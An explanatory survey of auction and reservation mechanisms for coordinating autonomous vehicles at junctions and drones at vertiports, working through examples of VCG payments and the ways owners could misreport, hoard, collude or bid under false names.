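# Strategic manipulation in market mechanisms that coordinate autonomous vehicles and AI agents

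## How auctions and reservations coordinate vehicles with different owners

Market mechanisms for vehicle coordination use requests, bids and payments to decide which vehicle may occupy a stretch of road, a landing pad or a block of airspace, and when. Much of the early work concerns self-driving cars at road junctions. These mechanisms matter because the vehicles have different owners, each of whom gains from going first and knows things about their own needs that nobody else can check. Strategic manipulation means exploiting that private knowledge, or some other gap in the rules, to do better than honest participation would allow.

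Two cars could reach a junction at the same moment on crossing roads, one carrying a passenger who is about to miss a train and the other returning empty to a depot. If one company ran both cars, its dispatcher would send the passenger through first. With different owners, the cars have no shared dispatcher, and both can claim to be in a hurry. For this reason, *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) classifies junction crossing as a competitive problem. It classifies parking as competitive among private cars but collaborative within a single fleet.

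The principal is the person or firm that a vehicle or AI agent acts for, and an owner is a firm that owns vehicles. The mechanism is the set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into an allocation and payments, and the operator is whoever runs it. A participant's delay cost, or value of time, is what avoiding one unit of waiting is worth to it. This might be 10 cents a second for a car with a late passenger and 1 cent a second for an empty car. Non-participants are people, such as pedestrians and human drivers, whom the allocation affects but who cannot bid or were never invited to.

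### Reservations

Most of the junction schemes build on a design that Dresner and Stone set out in *Multiagent Traffic Management* in 2004. Its basic unit is the reservation, an exclusive right to use a place during a stated time. A program at the junction, the intersection manager, divides the crossing area into a grid of tiles. An approaching car sends a message with its arrival time, speed, direction, size and acceleration limits. The manager simulates the crossing and calculates which tiles the car would cover at each time step, plus a few steps on either side for safety. If another car already holds one of those tiles at one of those times, the manager rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another. Otherwise the manager books the tiles.

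In a simulation of single-lane roads with light traffic (roughly one car every 20 seconds from each direction), cars using the protocol were delayed by 0.016 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 seconds at a traffic light with a 20-second cycle. All the cars followed the protocol, and none could turn. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) added turns, acceleration inside the junction and human drivers. With only autonomous cars on three-lane roads, average delay still rose no higher than about 0.35 seconds.

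This gain comes from packing cars closely together, not from prices. The manager resolves conflicting requests first-come, first-served, regardless of their value.

The 2008 design relies on cars to report their arrival times and speeds honestly. The manager estimates each car's distance by multiplying its stated arrival speed by the time left until its stated arrival, and uses this estimate to stop a car at the back of a lane from booking space that the car in front needs. Dresner and Stone say that cars could lie about their positions but have no incentive to misstate arrival times and speeds. That seems plausible under first-come, first-served, since a car that gives a false arrival time may get a slot it cannot use.

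The second place where a vehicle could benefit from lying is the field in the request that marks an emergency vehicle. While an emergency vehicle approaches, the manager grants reservations only to vehicles in its lane, so an ordinary car in that lane would benefit from setting the flag. The proposed remedy is a secret key or a cryptographic challenge, which can establish that a vehicle is an ambulance but not how late an ordinary passenger is. Designers of later schemes used money for that purpose.

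### From requests to bids

Vasirani and Ossowski (2012), in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, criticize first-come, first-served for two reasons. First, it ignores how differently people value their time, so an empty car crosses before an occupied one if its request arrives a moment earlier. Second, a single early request can delay everyone else. Suppose one car's path conflicts with all the others, but the others don't conflict with each other. All the other cars must wait if that car's request arrives first, whereas only that car waits if its request arrives last.

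Their alternative is an auction in which each request carries a bid for the whole bundle of tiles and times that the crossing needs. The manager collects bids for one second, spends another second searching for the compatible set with the highest total value, and confirms the winners. The idea is that a late passenger will bid more than an empty car, so the manager can use the bids to judge urgency, which it can't do from the order of requests.

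Vehicles can also trade priority without money. Dresner and Stone ended their 2008 article by suggesting a junction marketplace in which a car could accept a long wait one day in exchange for quick passage on a more important day. Later designs do this with karma, a credit that participants earn by yielding a resource and spend to gain priority, but cannot buy.

A bid reveals urgency only if the bidder has a reason to make it accurate. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan shows that the two obvious payment rules don't provide one. If the highest bidder wins and nobody pays, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays its own bid, everyone bids less than priority is worth to them, because a car that pays exactly that amount gains nothing. Vasirani and Ossowski's auction has this second problem because it charges winners their own bids.

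In 1961, the economist William Vickrey published an auction design in which bidders gain nothing by misstating what a slot is worth to them. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. According to Ausubel and Milgrom in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, economists largely ignored the design for a decade. Suppose two cars bid to avoid one second of waiting, which is worth 10 cents to a car with a late passenger and 1 cent to an empty car. If both bid their true values, the car with the late passenger wins and pays 1 cent. Bidding more would change nothing, and bidding below 1 cent would lose it a slot worth 10 cents. The empty car could win only by bidding above 10 cents, and would then pay 10 cents for something worth 1 cent.

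### Truthfulness and the VCG payment

A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can do better by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. It is incentive-compatible if no participant can do better by reporting falsely under stated assumptions, for example that the others are truthful. Strategyproofness is thus the strongest form of incentive compatibility. Usage varies, and Nisan treats the two terms as synonyms.

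*Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (Rey, Levin and Dixit, 2020) also distinguishes between static and dynamic guarantees of incentive compatibility. A static guarantee assumes that the operator knows all participants when it sets the payments. A dynamic guarantee allows for later arrivals, which occur at any real junction, so payments must take expected future traffic into account.

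The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment extends Vickrey's idea from one item to any allocation. The operator picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. The operator then charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others, which is the total value they could have had without it minus the total they get with it.

This mechanism is strategyproof. A participant's net benefit is its own value from the allocation, plus the others' reported value, minus what the others could have had in its absence. It cannot influence the last term. If its report is true, the operator maximises the sum of the first two. A false report can therefore only reduce that sum or leave it unchanged.

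*Incentive Mechanisms for Priority Queuing Problems* (Dolan, 1978) proved the corresponding result for queues. If the price of priority equals the delay cost imposed on others, users do best by revealing their true delay costs.

### Three vehicles at one junction

Vehicles A, B and C reach an intersection at the same time from different roads. Their delay costs are 10, 6 and 3 cents a second, respectively. They cross one at a time, and each crossing takes one second, so the first vehicle to cross does not wait, the second waits one second and the third waits two.

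In the order A, B, C, vehicle B loses 6 cents and C loses 6 cents (two seconds at 3 cents per second), for a total of 12 cents. The other five orders cost between 15 and 26 cents. First-come, first-served would produce the worst order, C, B, A, if the requests arrived in that order.

The VCG payments follow from removing one vehicle at a time.

- Without A, vehicle B would cross at once and C would wait one second, at a cost of 3 cents. With A present they lose 12 cents between them. A pays the difference, 9 cents.
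- Without B, vehicle C would wait one second instead of two. B pays 3 cents.
- Without C, nothing would change for A or B. C pays nothing.

Each vehicle therefore pays the sum of the delay costs reported by the vehicles behind it. Its own report affects its payment only by changing its place in the queue, so comparing the places is enough to show whether any lie is profitable. The table gives each vehicle's waiting cost plus payment, in cents, for every place it could obtain while the other two report truthfully.

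| Vehicle (true delay cost) | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10) | 0 + 9 = **9** | 10 + 3 = 13 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| B (6) | 0 + 13 = 13 | 6 + 3 = **9** | 12 + 0 = 12 |
| C (3) | 0 + 16 = 16 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 6 + 0 = **6** |

In every row, the lowest figure is for the place that the vehicle gets by reporting truthfully. For example, B could go first by reporting 11 cents, but it would pay 13 cents to save 6 cents of waiting. Truthful reporting is best even if the others are dishonest. To move up one place, a vehicle pays the reported delay cost of the vehicle it overtakes and saves one second of its own time, so overtaking is worthwhile only when its own delay cost is higher than that reported cost. A vehicle that reports truthfully overtakes in exactly those cases.

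*Positional queuetions* (Yankovskiy, 2025) covers the general case, where service times differ. The efficient order ranks participants by delay cost divided by service time, and each pays its own service time multiplied by the total delay cost of everyone behind it. If A were a long truck that needed four seconds to cross, its ratio would fall to 2.5 and it would go last, behind C.

In the example, the vehicles together lose 12 cents from waiting and pay the operator another 12 cents, for a total of 24. If the operator chose the order at random, each vehicle would wait one second on average, and together they would lose 19 cents. Only A does better in the auction, losing 9 cents instead of 10. B and C are worse off unless the operator returns the money, and no vehicle's refund can depend on its own report, or the truthfulness result fails.

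Second, truthful reporting is not the only stable outcome. Yankovskiy's condition for a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids in which no vehicle gains by changing only its own bid, also allows bluffs. Suppose B reports 12, A reports 5 and C reports 1. B goes first, then A, then C, and the total cost of waiting is 16 cents instead of 12. A bears 11 cents and would bear 13 if it outbid B, so it has no reason to do so. B bears 6 cents, less than the 9 it bears when everyone is honest. The bluff is risky, since B overpays if A reports its true 10. Strategyproofness does not rule out this outcome, because it guarantees only that no vehicle can do better than reporting truthfully, whatever the others report.

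### Where manipulation can enter

The proof also assumes one round with everyone present, one vehicle per principal, principals who care only about their own time and money, and an operator who applies the rule as announced. Most manipulations in the literature exploit a failure of one of these assumptions.

- Misreporting is a false statement of delay cost, or of a fact such as arrival time. It can pay wherever the payment rule is not strategyproof, and a static rule can lose its guarantee when traffic keeps arriving. C pays nothing above because nobody is behind it. A fourth vehicle could pull up a second later.
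- Hoarding means booking more than one needs, or booking early in order to block others. Vasirani and Ossowski let a bidder withdraw a bid and submit a new one, but never a lower one. Otherwise a car could scare rivals off a slot with an inflated early bid and then take the same slot cheaply.
- Collusion is joint behaviour by separate principals that benefits them at the expense of the operator or of others, whether they agree on it or fall into it tacitly. The proof rules out gains for a vehicle that lies alone, but B and C could both report less to cut A's bill, and A could share the saving with them.
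- A false-name bid is a bid that one principal places under an additional identity. The operator sees two participants where there is one.
- Spite is a willingness to harm a rival even without a gain for oneself. If B reports 9 cents instead of 6, its own place and payment stay the same and A pays 12 cents instead of 9.
- Cheating by the operator needs no false report from any vehicle. An operator who alone sees the bids can tell A that B reported 9 cents and keep the extra 3. In the 2008 reservation protocol a driver program does not even know which rule the manager applies. That is a convenience when the only concern is safety, and a weakness once the manager collects money.

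The same questions arise for AI agents that buy, book and bargain for rival principals, because each agent acts on private information about what its principal would pay, and the principal may profit if the agent hides or distorts it. These agents can also place many bids with little effort and adjust them faster than a person can follow, so loopholes that few human bidders would bother with may become worth using.

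Each kind of evidence on manipulation has limits. A proof covers every report a participant could make, but only under its assumptions. Traffic simulations can estimate delays and losses, though the simulated drivers try only the tricks programmed into them. Experiments with people test whether bidders find and use profitable lies, usually for small stakes. Records of working systems show manipulation with real money at stake, but they leave out cases that nobody detected. Experiments with AI agents show what particular models did under particular instructions, and newer models may behave differently.

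## Proofs about truthful reports by single vehicles

First-come, first-served ignores urgency, so vehicles have no reason to lie about it, but they can still lie about when they want to cross. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, analysed this lie for two vehicles whose paths conflict.

### Two vehicles that want the same moment

Each vehicle privately knows the earliest time it could reach the junction and the time it would like to cross, for example because it could then keep a steady speed. Crossing earlier or later than it would like causes the vehicle a loss that grows faster than the deviation (for example, as the square of the deviation). Both vehicles report a crossing time to the manager. The vehicle with the earlier report crosses at the time it reported, and the other follows when the junction is clear. If the reports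 are tied, a coin toss decides which vehicle crosses first.

Unlike Dresner and Stone's manager, this one looks at both requests together, and "first" means the earlier requested crossing time.

The simplest way for a vehicle to lie is to ask to cross now, take the slot and arrive late. Sayin and colleagues rule this out by requiring each vehicle to use the junction exactly at its allocated time, but they show that vehicles still misreport under this rule.

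Suppose both vehicles want to cross at second 10, a crossing takes 4 seconds, and reports come in steps of 0.1 seconds. Both could arrive by second 8. If both are honest, a coin toss decides which crosses at 10 and which at 14.1. Either would do better by reporting 9.9, because crossing 0.1 seconds early is much better than an even chance of crossing 4.1 seconds late. The other vehicle then has a reason to report 9.8, and so on until both report 8. At that point, the winner of the coin toss crosses 2 seconds early and the loser 2.1 seconds late, so neither gains by lying further to go first. With these numbers, both reporting 8 is the only equilibrium in which neither vehicle randomises.

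In this case, lying halves the total cost if costs are squared deviations, from 16.8 when both vehicles are honest to 8.4 when both report 8. The manager never allocates a time before the reported one, so one vehicle bears the whole deviation when both are honest.

In less benign cases, a vehicle can gain by reporting a time it cannot meet. Suppose one of the two vehicles cannot arrive before 9.5. If it reports 8.1 and its rival responds with 8.0, it crosses at 12.1. If it reports 9.5 instead, its rival can report 9.4, and it has to wait until 13.5 to cross. The exact-use rule doesn't deter this bluff, because the bluffer never receives the time it asked for. A vehicle that wants the later time may also cross first because it can reach the junction sooner. Truthful reporting is safe only when the desired times differ by more than the time one crossing takes.

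The proposed remedy is a program that reports on the vehicles' behalf. Each vehicle tells the program its earliest and desired times. The program computes the equilibria of the reporting game, picks the one with the lowest total cost, and sends the manager the two reports from that equilibrium. Sayin and colleagues call this mechanism strategyproof. They appeal to the revelation principle, which lets a designer build a mechanism that carries out the participants' strategies for them, so that they can report truthfully.

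That argument has a gap. An equilibrium rules out gains only while the other vehicle's report stays fixed. But a vehicle that lies to the program changes both reports, because the program recalculates the whole equilibrium.

The paper's own formulas give a counterexample. Suppose a crossing still takes 4 seconds, vehicle 1 wants to cross at second 9 and vehicle 2 at second 10, and both could arrive by second 5. If both report truthfully, vehicle 1 crosses at 7.5 and vehicle 2 at 11.6. If vehicle 1 reports 9.8, it crosses at 7.9, which is 1.1 seconds from its true preference instead of 1.5. Vehicle 2 then crosses at 12.0 and is 2 seconds late instead of 1.6. Vehicle 1 needs to know roughly what vehicle 2 wants, because reporting a time later than 10 would make it cross second. But it can gain by lying when vehicle 2 is honest, so the mechanism isn't incentive-compatible even in the weaker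 sense.

### Lane-mates who pool their bids

Vehicle 1 could shift delay onto vehicle 2 because it didn't have to pay for doing so. Payments can prevent this only if the rule charges the right amount, and a rule similar to Vickrey's can still reward lying.

*Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) describes an auction in which drivers can bid even when they are stuck behind another car. A passenger running late in the second car in a lane benefits when the front car leaves, and so can add a bid to that car's own. The junction totals the bids for each lane's front car and admits the car with the highest total. Those who bid for that car pay the runner-up's total, split in proportion to their bids.

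In the paper's example, car B is at the front of its lane and bids 30 cents, and car G is waiting behind it and bids 20. Their total of 50 cents beats the 40 cents bid for another car, E. B and G must together pay 40 cents, which they split in proportion to their bids, so B pays 24 and G pays 16.

Suppose G's quicker progress is really worth 20 cents to it. The table shows what happens if G reports a different value while the other bids stay the same.

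| G's bid (cents) | Total for B | Does B go next? | G pays (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (true) | 50 | Yes | 16.0 |
| 15 | 45 | Yes | 13.3 |
| 11 | 41 | Yes | 10.7 |
| 9 | 39 | No | 0 |

By bidding 11 instead of 20, G gets the same result and saves more than 5 cents. The rule is therefore not truthful, even in a single round with nobody else arriving. This is because G's share of the bill is its bid divided by the total for its lane, which rises with its bid whenever someone else in the lane also bids. If B had bid alone, it would pay the whole bill at any winning bid, and the rule would be an ordinary second-price auction.

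B has the same incentive to underbid. If G bids 20, B could bid 21 and pay 20.5 cents instead of 24. But if B bids 21 and G bids 11, their total of 32 loses to E, although going next is worth 50 cents to them and 40 to the other side. Underbidding may therefore let the wrong car cross as well as reduce the payment to the operator.

The VCG payment would remove the incentive to misreport. Without G, B's bid of 30 cents would lose to 40, so G's presence makes the other side lose 40 cents of value and B gain 30. G therefore pays the difference, 10 cents, as long as it bids more than 10. By the same calculation, B pays 20. The operator collects 30 cents instead of 40, and it cannot divide the missing 10 in proportion to the bids without making each vehicle's payment depend on its own bid again.

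The example contradicts Rey and colleagues, who list Carlino's rule as incentive-compatible in the static case. Carlino and colleagues describe the rule as inspired by the Clarke-Groves tax (the "CG" in VCG), but they don't claim it is incentive-compatible, and they say that agents in a real market would try to strategize.

Their traffic simulations don't test the flaw, because every driver followed a bidding program fixed in advance. The program meant for general use, the "fair wallet", divides the driver's remaining budget equally among the junctions still ahead and never pays for a car in front. It would have bid nothing in G's position. The problem could be worse at traffic signals, where the auction sells a whole green phase and everyone who can use it may bid. With many bidders on the same side, one driver's contribution rarely decides the result, so drivers are tempted to bid close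 to nothing.

Repeated rounds also create a difficulty, because G's 16 cents pays only for B's departure and G must bid again once it reaches the front. If cars with higher bids keep arriving in other lanes, G will have gained little from its payment.

Boyles later supervised a dissertation on the same problem, Liao's *Modular autonomous intersection management simulation for stochastic and priority auction paradigms* (2021). It compared first-price and second-price rules with a new payment based on the cost that the winner imposes on others. In simulation, the new payment encouraged truthful reports more than the other two did, but this does not prove that honesty is always best.

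### Charging for vehicles that have not arrived

A correct one-round VCG payment does not account for the fourth vehicle that arrives a second later. Rey, Levin and Dixit designed their mechanism to include that vehicle. They circulated the paper as a preprint in 2020 and published it in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2021.

Only the vehicle at the front of each lane bids. It declares its delay cost once, on reaching the front, and the operator always serves the highest declared cost next. Let v be a driver's true delay cost and b the delay cost it declares. The driver wants to minimise

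v × W(b) + P(b),

where W(b) is its expected waiting time and P(b) is its payment. A higher declaration shortens the wait and raises the payment. The operator's task is to find a payment that makes b = v the best choice.

The operator starts with the waiting time, which it calculates with a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. From one driver's point of view, every other lane is either empty, occupied by a lower bidder or occupied by a higher bidder. The driver crosses as soon as no higher bidder is left. When a higher bidder leaves, three things can happen in its lane at the next step:

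- Nobody arrives, with probability 1 − p.
- A lower bidder arrives, with probability p × F(b).
- A higher bidder arrives, with probability p × (1 − F(b)).

Here p is the chance that a vehicle arrives, and F(b) is the share of drivers who declare less than b. Empty lanes can fill up in the same way.

The paper's example has three lanes, a crossing time of one second and an arrival probability of one third. Delay costs are spread evenly between $5 and $10 an hour. A driver who declares $7 finds one higher bidder and one lower bidder in the other lanes. A static calculation would give the driver a wait of one second. But there is a 1 in 5 chance (one third times three fifths) that another higher bidder replaces the one that leaves, and this can happen again. The expected wait is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − 1/5), or 1.25 seconds.

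The payment is the expected delay cost that the vehicle imposes on others. If it had declared the minimum of $5, it would have waited 4.12 seconds on average. Declaring $7 shifts 2.87 of those seconds onto others, with about 1.93 seconds falling on the lower bidder already waiting and 0.94 seconds on vehicles yet to arrive. The lower bidder loses more than the one second the crossing takes because vehicles that outbid it may arrive during that second and also go first.

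The operator prices each part of the delay at the cost to whoever bears it, using the declared cost for the bidder already waiting and an average over likely costs for future arrivals. The two charges are 0.32 and 0.13 cents, so the driver pays 0.45 cents and bears another 0.24 cents in waiting. Under a static VCG payment, the driver would pay for one second of the lower bidder's time, about 0.17 cents.

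The proof adapts Dolan's argument for queues. A driver who overbids to overtake a waiting vehicle pays more than the time saved is worth, as in the example with vehicles A, B and C. Overbidding also stops some later arrivals from overtaking, but the driver then pays those vehicles' delay costs, which are again higher than its own. A driver who underbids misses the chance to buy time for less than it is worth.

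This guarantee holds on average over future traffic if later declarations follow the distribution the operator expects. Rey and colleagues also call their mechanism strategyproof, but the theorem establishes only dynamic incentive compatibility.

The same three-lane model shows why a static payment fails. Suppose a driver's true delay cost is $6 an hour and rivals have declared $7 and $9.

| Declaration | Expected wait (seconds) | Cost of waiting (cents) | Static payment (cents) | Total (cents) |
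| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 (true) | 3.30 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Just above $7 | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Under the static rule, this driver pays for one second of the overtaken rival's time, but the lie saves the driver about two seconds. With the online payment, the same lie would raise the charge by almost 0.4 cents and save waiting time worth only 0.34 cents.

To see whether such gains persist on average, Rey and colleagues simulated one million users at a four-lane junction. Vehicles arrived at an average rate of one per second, the most the junction could serve. For each combination of true and declared delay cost, they compared the average total cost with that of reporting truthfully. With the online payment, truthful reporting gave the lowest cost in almost every case. With the static payment, users could lower their costs by overbidding. The paper's introduction says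 that static payments reward underbidding, but in its results, including those for lanes with unequal traffic, users gained by overbidding.

The simulation follows the same rules as the model behind the proof, so it mainly confirms the calculation. It does not include users who look for other ways to manipulate the mechanism, or changes in traffic that the operator did not expect.

One experiment shows what happens when the operator's estimate of arrival probabilities is wrong. The four lanes had arrival probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. A simpler version of the mechanism, which treats all lanes alike, used the average of 0.25 and gave vehicles an incentive to report truthfully only in the lane where that figure was correct. A fuller version, which tracks each lane separately, did so in all four lanes.

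Real arrival rates change when a train comes in or a nearby road closes. Rey and colleagues assume that the operator can learn the rates and the distribution of delay costs by observation. Learning arrival rates seems feasible, but the operator can observe only the delay costs that vehicles declare, so earlier false reports could distort the prices meant to keep later reports truthful.

The fuller version is also slow. It needs slightly less than 0.1 seconds per user with four lanes, more than 10 seconds with six, and more than 1,000 seconds with eight. An ordinary crossroads with two approach lanes on each side has eight lanes, and the model allows one second per crossing. The simpler version needs less than 0.1 seconds even with eight lanes, so the operator of a large junction has to choose between getting prices in time and getting the right price for each lane.

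Other designs put more emphasis on fast computation. *GAMEOPT+* (Suriyarachchi, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) orders vehicles with a sponsored search auction, the format search engines use to sell advertising positions, and then calculates a safe speed for each vehicle. The calculation takes under 10 milliseconds at traffic volumes above 10,000 vehicles an hour. The literature review *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (2023) groups this family of auctions with VCG and Rey's mechanism as ways to encourage truthful reports. Truthfulness depends on the payment rule and its assumptions about later arrivals, not on computation speed.

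Rey's mechanism would have two further limits even with perfect forecasts and unlimited computing power. First, vehicles behind the front one cannot bid. This avoids the free-riding in Carlino's scheme, but a passenger rushing to hospital in the third car has no way to show that the trip is urgent. Second, the highest bidder always goes next, so low bidders can wait a very long time. When more vehicles arrived than the junction could serve, waiting times rose steeply for users with delay costs below about $7 an hour. Rey and colleagues leave fairness to future work.

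### Reporting a time slot instead of an exact time

An operator could also accept a small incentive to lie in return for simpler rules. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai and Kawase, 2026) studies a managed lane for automated vehicles with a single bottleneck. As in Sayin's game, each vehicle has a private preferred time, but here it chooses from a menu of slots, each perhaps 15 minutes wide, and pays a toll.

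The operator schedules all vehicles to minimise the total cost of being early or late, treating the middle of each reported slot as the vehicle's preferred time. Vehicles in the same slot receive random positions within the interval the operator assigns to that slot. The toll at each moment equals the value of a small increase in capacity at that moment, and everyone who passes then pays the same amount. VCG payments would have to be calculated separately for each vehicle, and participants would find them hard to check.

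This mechanism cannot be exactly truthful, because a vehicle whose preferred time is near the boundary between two slots may do slightly better by reporting the neighbouring slot. Sakai and Kawase therefore use an approximate standard, ε-strategyproofness, which requires that no vehicle can cut its expected cost, toll included, by more than ε through a false report. They assume that each vehicle takes the overall schedule and tolls as given, so the standard applies when there are many vehicles and is weaker than the strategyproofness of VCG.

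Their main theorem is that the largest possible gain shrinks with the square of the slot width, so halving the slots cuts it to a quarter. For a vehicle whose preferred time is exactly the middle of its slot, the toll and the cost of being early or late add up to the same amount anywhere in the interval assigned to that slot. A vehicle whose preferred time is slightly off the middle can gain by moving, but only in proportion to that offset, which is at most half a slot. A move to the next slot also shifts its passage by only about a slot width. The gain depends on the product of the offset and the shift, so it scales with the square of the slot width.

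The theorem needs several conditions:

- No single vehicle can noticeably change the schedule or the tolls. An owner with dozens of vehicles in one slot might not satisfy this.
- Vehicles differ only in their preferred times. They all suffer equally from a given delay, so the theorem does not cover lies about urgency.
- The bottleneck runs at full capacity throughout the period.
- The number of vehicles that prefer each time changes smoothly, and at its peak it is between one and two times capacity.
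- The cost of being early or late rises ever more steeply with the deviation, and the two sides are not too different. Let η be 1 minus capacity divided by peak demand. The smallest curvature of the cost function, divided by the largest, must then exceed η + η². If peak demand is 1.33 times capacity, the ratio must exceed 0.31, and near twice capacity it must exceed 0.75.

In the main numerical example, 720 vehicles pass through a bottleneck with a capacity of 1.5 vehicles a minute. A vehicle could gain less than 1% of the average cost per vehicle (toll included) from its best lie when slots were 15 minutes or narrower, and less than 0.1% when they were 6 minutes or narrower. Total scheduling cost was 1.5% above the optimum with 15-minute slots. When every vehicle could choose its best report, fewer than 4% lied.

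Peak demand in this example is 2.66 times capacity, well outside the theorem's conditions, so the proof does not guarantee the 1% figure, which was computed for one set of parameters. The gain kept shrinking at close to the predicted rate under four patterns of demand and with lateness penalized up to five times as heavily as earliness, which suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary.

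This depends on the toll. Sakai and Kawase prove that without it, the gain from lying stays above a fixed amount, however narrow the slots become. Suppose the vehicles' preferred times are spread evenly over six hours, but the bottleneck needs eight hours to serve them all. The operator keeps the vehicles in order and stretches the schedule by a third, outward from the middle. A vehicle that wants to pass 90 minutes after the midpoint is then assigned a time 120 minutes after it. If the vehicle claims to want 67.5 minutes instead, it gets exactly 90, and narrower slots let it target that time more precisely.

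The toll would charge the vehicle for moving towards the busy middle of the period, which would cancel its gain. In the classic theory of road pricing, tolls persuade drivers to spread out their trips. Here the operator already decides when everyone passes, so the toll is used to make vehicles report truthfully.

Some designers avoid using money. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) proposes that the operator shift the timestamps on vehicles' requests, which lengthens or shortens their expected delay at a junction depending on the route they take. The aim is to steer traffic towards an equilibrium in which no vehicle can find a quicker route and total delay is lower. These shifts can partly replace a toll in influencing route choice. Getting vehicles to report their preferred times truthfully is a separate problem, for which Sakai and Kawase found the toll necessary.

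## Proofs about owners with fleets in shared airspace

The proofs for junctions treat each vehicle as a separate bidder. A delivery firm with 500 drones chooses all 500 reports together, so a payment rule that makes truthful reporting the best strategy for a single vehicle can fail to do so for the firm.

In the earlier example, vehicles A, B and C cross in that order, and B pays 3 cents for delaying C. If one firm owns both B and C, it pays for delaying its own vehicle. It can avoid the charge by reporting that C's delay cost is zero, which leaves the order unchanged.

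The remedy is to calculate one VCG payment per owner. The operator leaves all of the firm's vehicles out of the calculation at once and charges the firm for what the other owners lose because of them. B and C do not delay A, so the firm pays nothing and has no reason to lie. But the operator must know which vehicles have the same owner, and an owner may hide this by bidding under several names.

Airspace adds a second complication because an aircraft parked at a vertiport (a take-off and landing site for air taxis) occupies its spot until its owner moves it, whereas a car clears a junction by crossing it. If every spot is full, one aircraft has to leave before another can land.

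### Free reservations reward hoarding

Most proposals for managing drone traffic let owners reserve airspace for free and cancel later. The European Union's 2021 rules, for example, provide for first-come, first-served reservations. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks, 2021) argues that this encourages hoarding once the airspace becomes congested. Because booking is free and waiting risks losing the slot to a rival, a strategic owner should reserve as much airspace as it can, as early as it can. Hoarding is less of a problem at a road junction, since a car sends its request only as it approaches.

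The operator could limit how many reservations an owner makes or how often it cancels, but Seuken and colleagues warn that such fixes often cause new problems. A single limit is hard to set when one owner makes thousands of flights a day and another makes one a month.

Some proposals instead call for collecting data, looking for manipulation and then correcting the rules. Seuken and colleagues consider this approach flawed, because the data may look good even when the mechanism works badly. They compare it with school assignment in cities that ask parents to rank schools. Under many of these schemes, parents do best by ranking first an attractive school that is likely to accept their child, even if they prefer another. The records then show that most children got their first choice. An airspace log could be misleading in the same way. An owner who expects a popular landing spot to be taken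 may request a worse one, and the log would show that the request was granted.

Physical measurements catch only some false reports. *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies aircraft that misreport when they will reach a vertiport. The operator compares each report with a sensor estimate and discards the report if the two differ by more than the sensor's error margin. If sensor errors are equally likely in both directions, a lie as large as that margin passes about half the time.

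Im and colleagues therefore tested a cautious scheduling rule that gives less weight to reports from distrusted aircraft and plans for the worst arrival time consistent with sensor data. In simulations of five aircraft, two of which could lie, the rule cut the average cost of schedule changes by about 19–26% when the liars tried to cause disruption and raised it by 5–11% when everyone was honest. The rule limits the damage from lies but does not make honesty the best choice.

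Seuken and colleagues would rather build good incentives into the rules from the start. They interviewed ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies, and derived five design aims:

- Efficiency means that airspace goes where it creates the most value. As at junctions, first-come, first-served can fail here, since a surveyor who could fly at any time of day may book early and block an urgent delivery.
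- Fairness has no agreed definition. First-come, first-served gives everyone the same chance to be first but disadvantages owners who cannot plan ahead. An auction treats all bids alike, but some bidders have more money.
- Simplicity matters because nobody can state a value for every possible flight path. Asking only for the preferred path is easy, but it gives the operator no way to weigh one owner's needs against another's.
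- Incentives should make truthful reporting the best choice. Strategyproofness is the ideal, though often out of reach when requests keep arriving. The rules should also resist false names, collusion and spite.
- Scalability means that the system keeps working as the number of drones grows, although finding the best allocation is usually a very hard computing problem.

No design can maximise all five. Charging for reserved space discourages hoarding and lets urgent flights go first, but many interviewees feared that rich firms would dominate. Seuken and colleagues reply that a parcel company earns only cents per flight and would have no reason to regularly outbid a wedding photographer. They assume that firms bid in order to fly, not to keep rivals out.

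Tokens that owners cannot buy would avoid the problem of unequal wealth, but someone has to decide how many each owner gets. If the number depends on reported needs, owners will exaggerate them. If it depends on past flights, owners may fly unnecessary ones.

### An auction for occupied landing spots

*Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (Su, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2024) adapts the VCG payment to fleets and occupied spots. The paper calls this an exchange problem because the spot one owner wants may hold another owner's aircraft.

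Each owner submits a menu of routes for every aircraft, with a bid for each route. A route specifies a departure time, a destination and an arrival time, and staying parked is also an option. Each vertiport has limits on how many aircraft can arrive, depart and park in each time slot. Among the allocations that respect these limits, the operator chooses the one with the highest welfare:

welfare = Σ ρᵢVᵢ − λ Σ C

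Here Vᵢ is the total that owner i bids for the routes its aircraft receive, and ρᵢ is the weight that the operator gives that owner. C is the congestion cost at one vertiport in one time slot, and the second sum covers all vertiports and slots. Each additional parked aircraft adds at least as much to C as the one before. The factor λ sets how much congestion counts relative to the owners' values.

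The weights let the operator favour newcomers over large incumbents. Su and colleagues suggest the logarithm of an owner's fleet size as one possible weight. That seems to work against this purpose, because the logarithm rises with fleet size and is zero for an owner with a single aircraft.

Owner i pays

(1/ρᵢ) × (the highest welfare the others could have if owner i bid zero − the others' welfare in the chosen allocation).

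Both terms include the congestion cost, so an owner whose aircraft crowds a vertiport may have to pay for the crowding even if the aircraft takes no one else's place. Dividing by the weight converts the result back into money.

Su and colleagues compute the first term by keeping every aircraft in the calculation and replacing the owner's bids with zeros, which they call pseudo-bids. An ordinary VCG calculation would remove the owner and its fleet, and so would treat the spots held by its parked aircraft as available. If a parked aircraft had nowhere else to go, nobody else could land in its spot whatever its owner bid, yet the ordinary calculation would charge the owner for blocking it.

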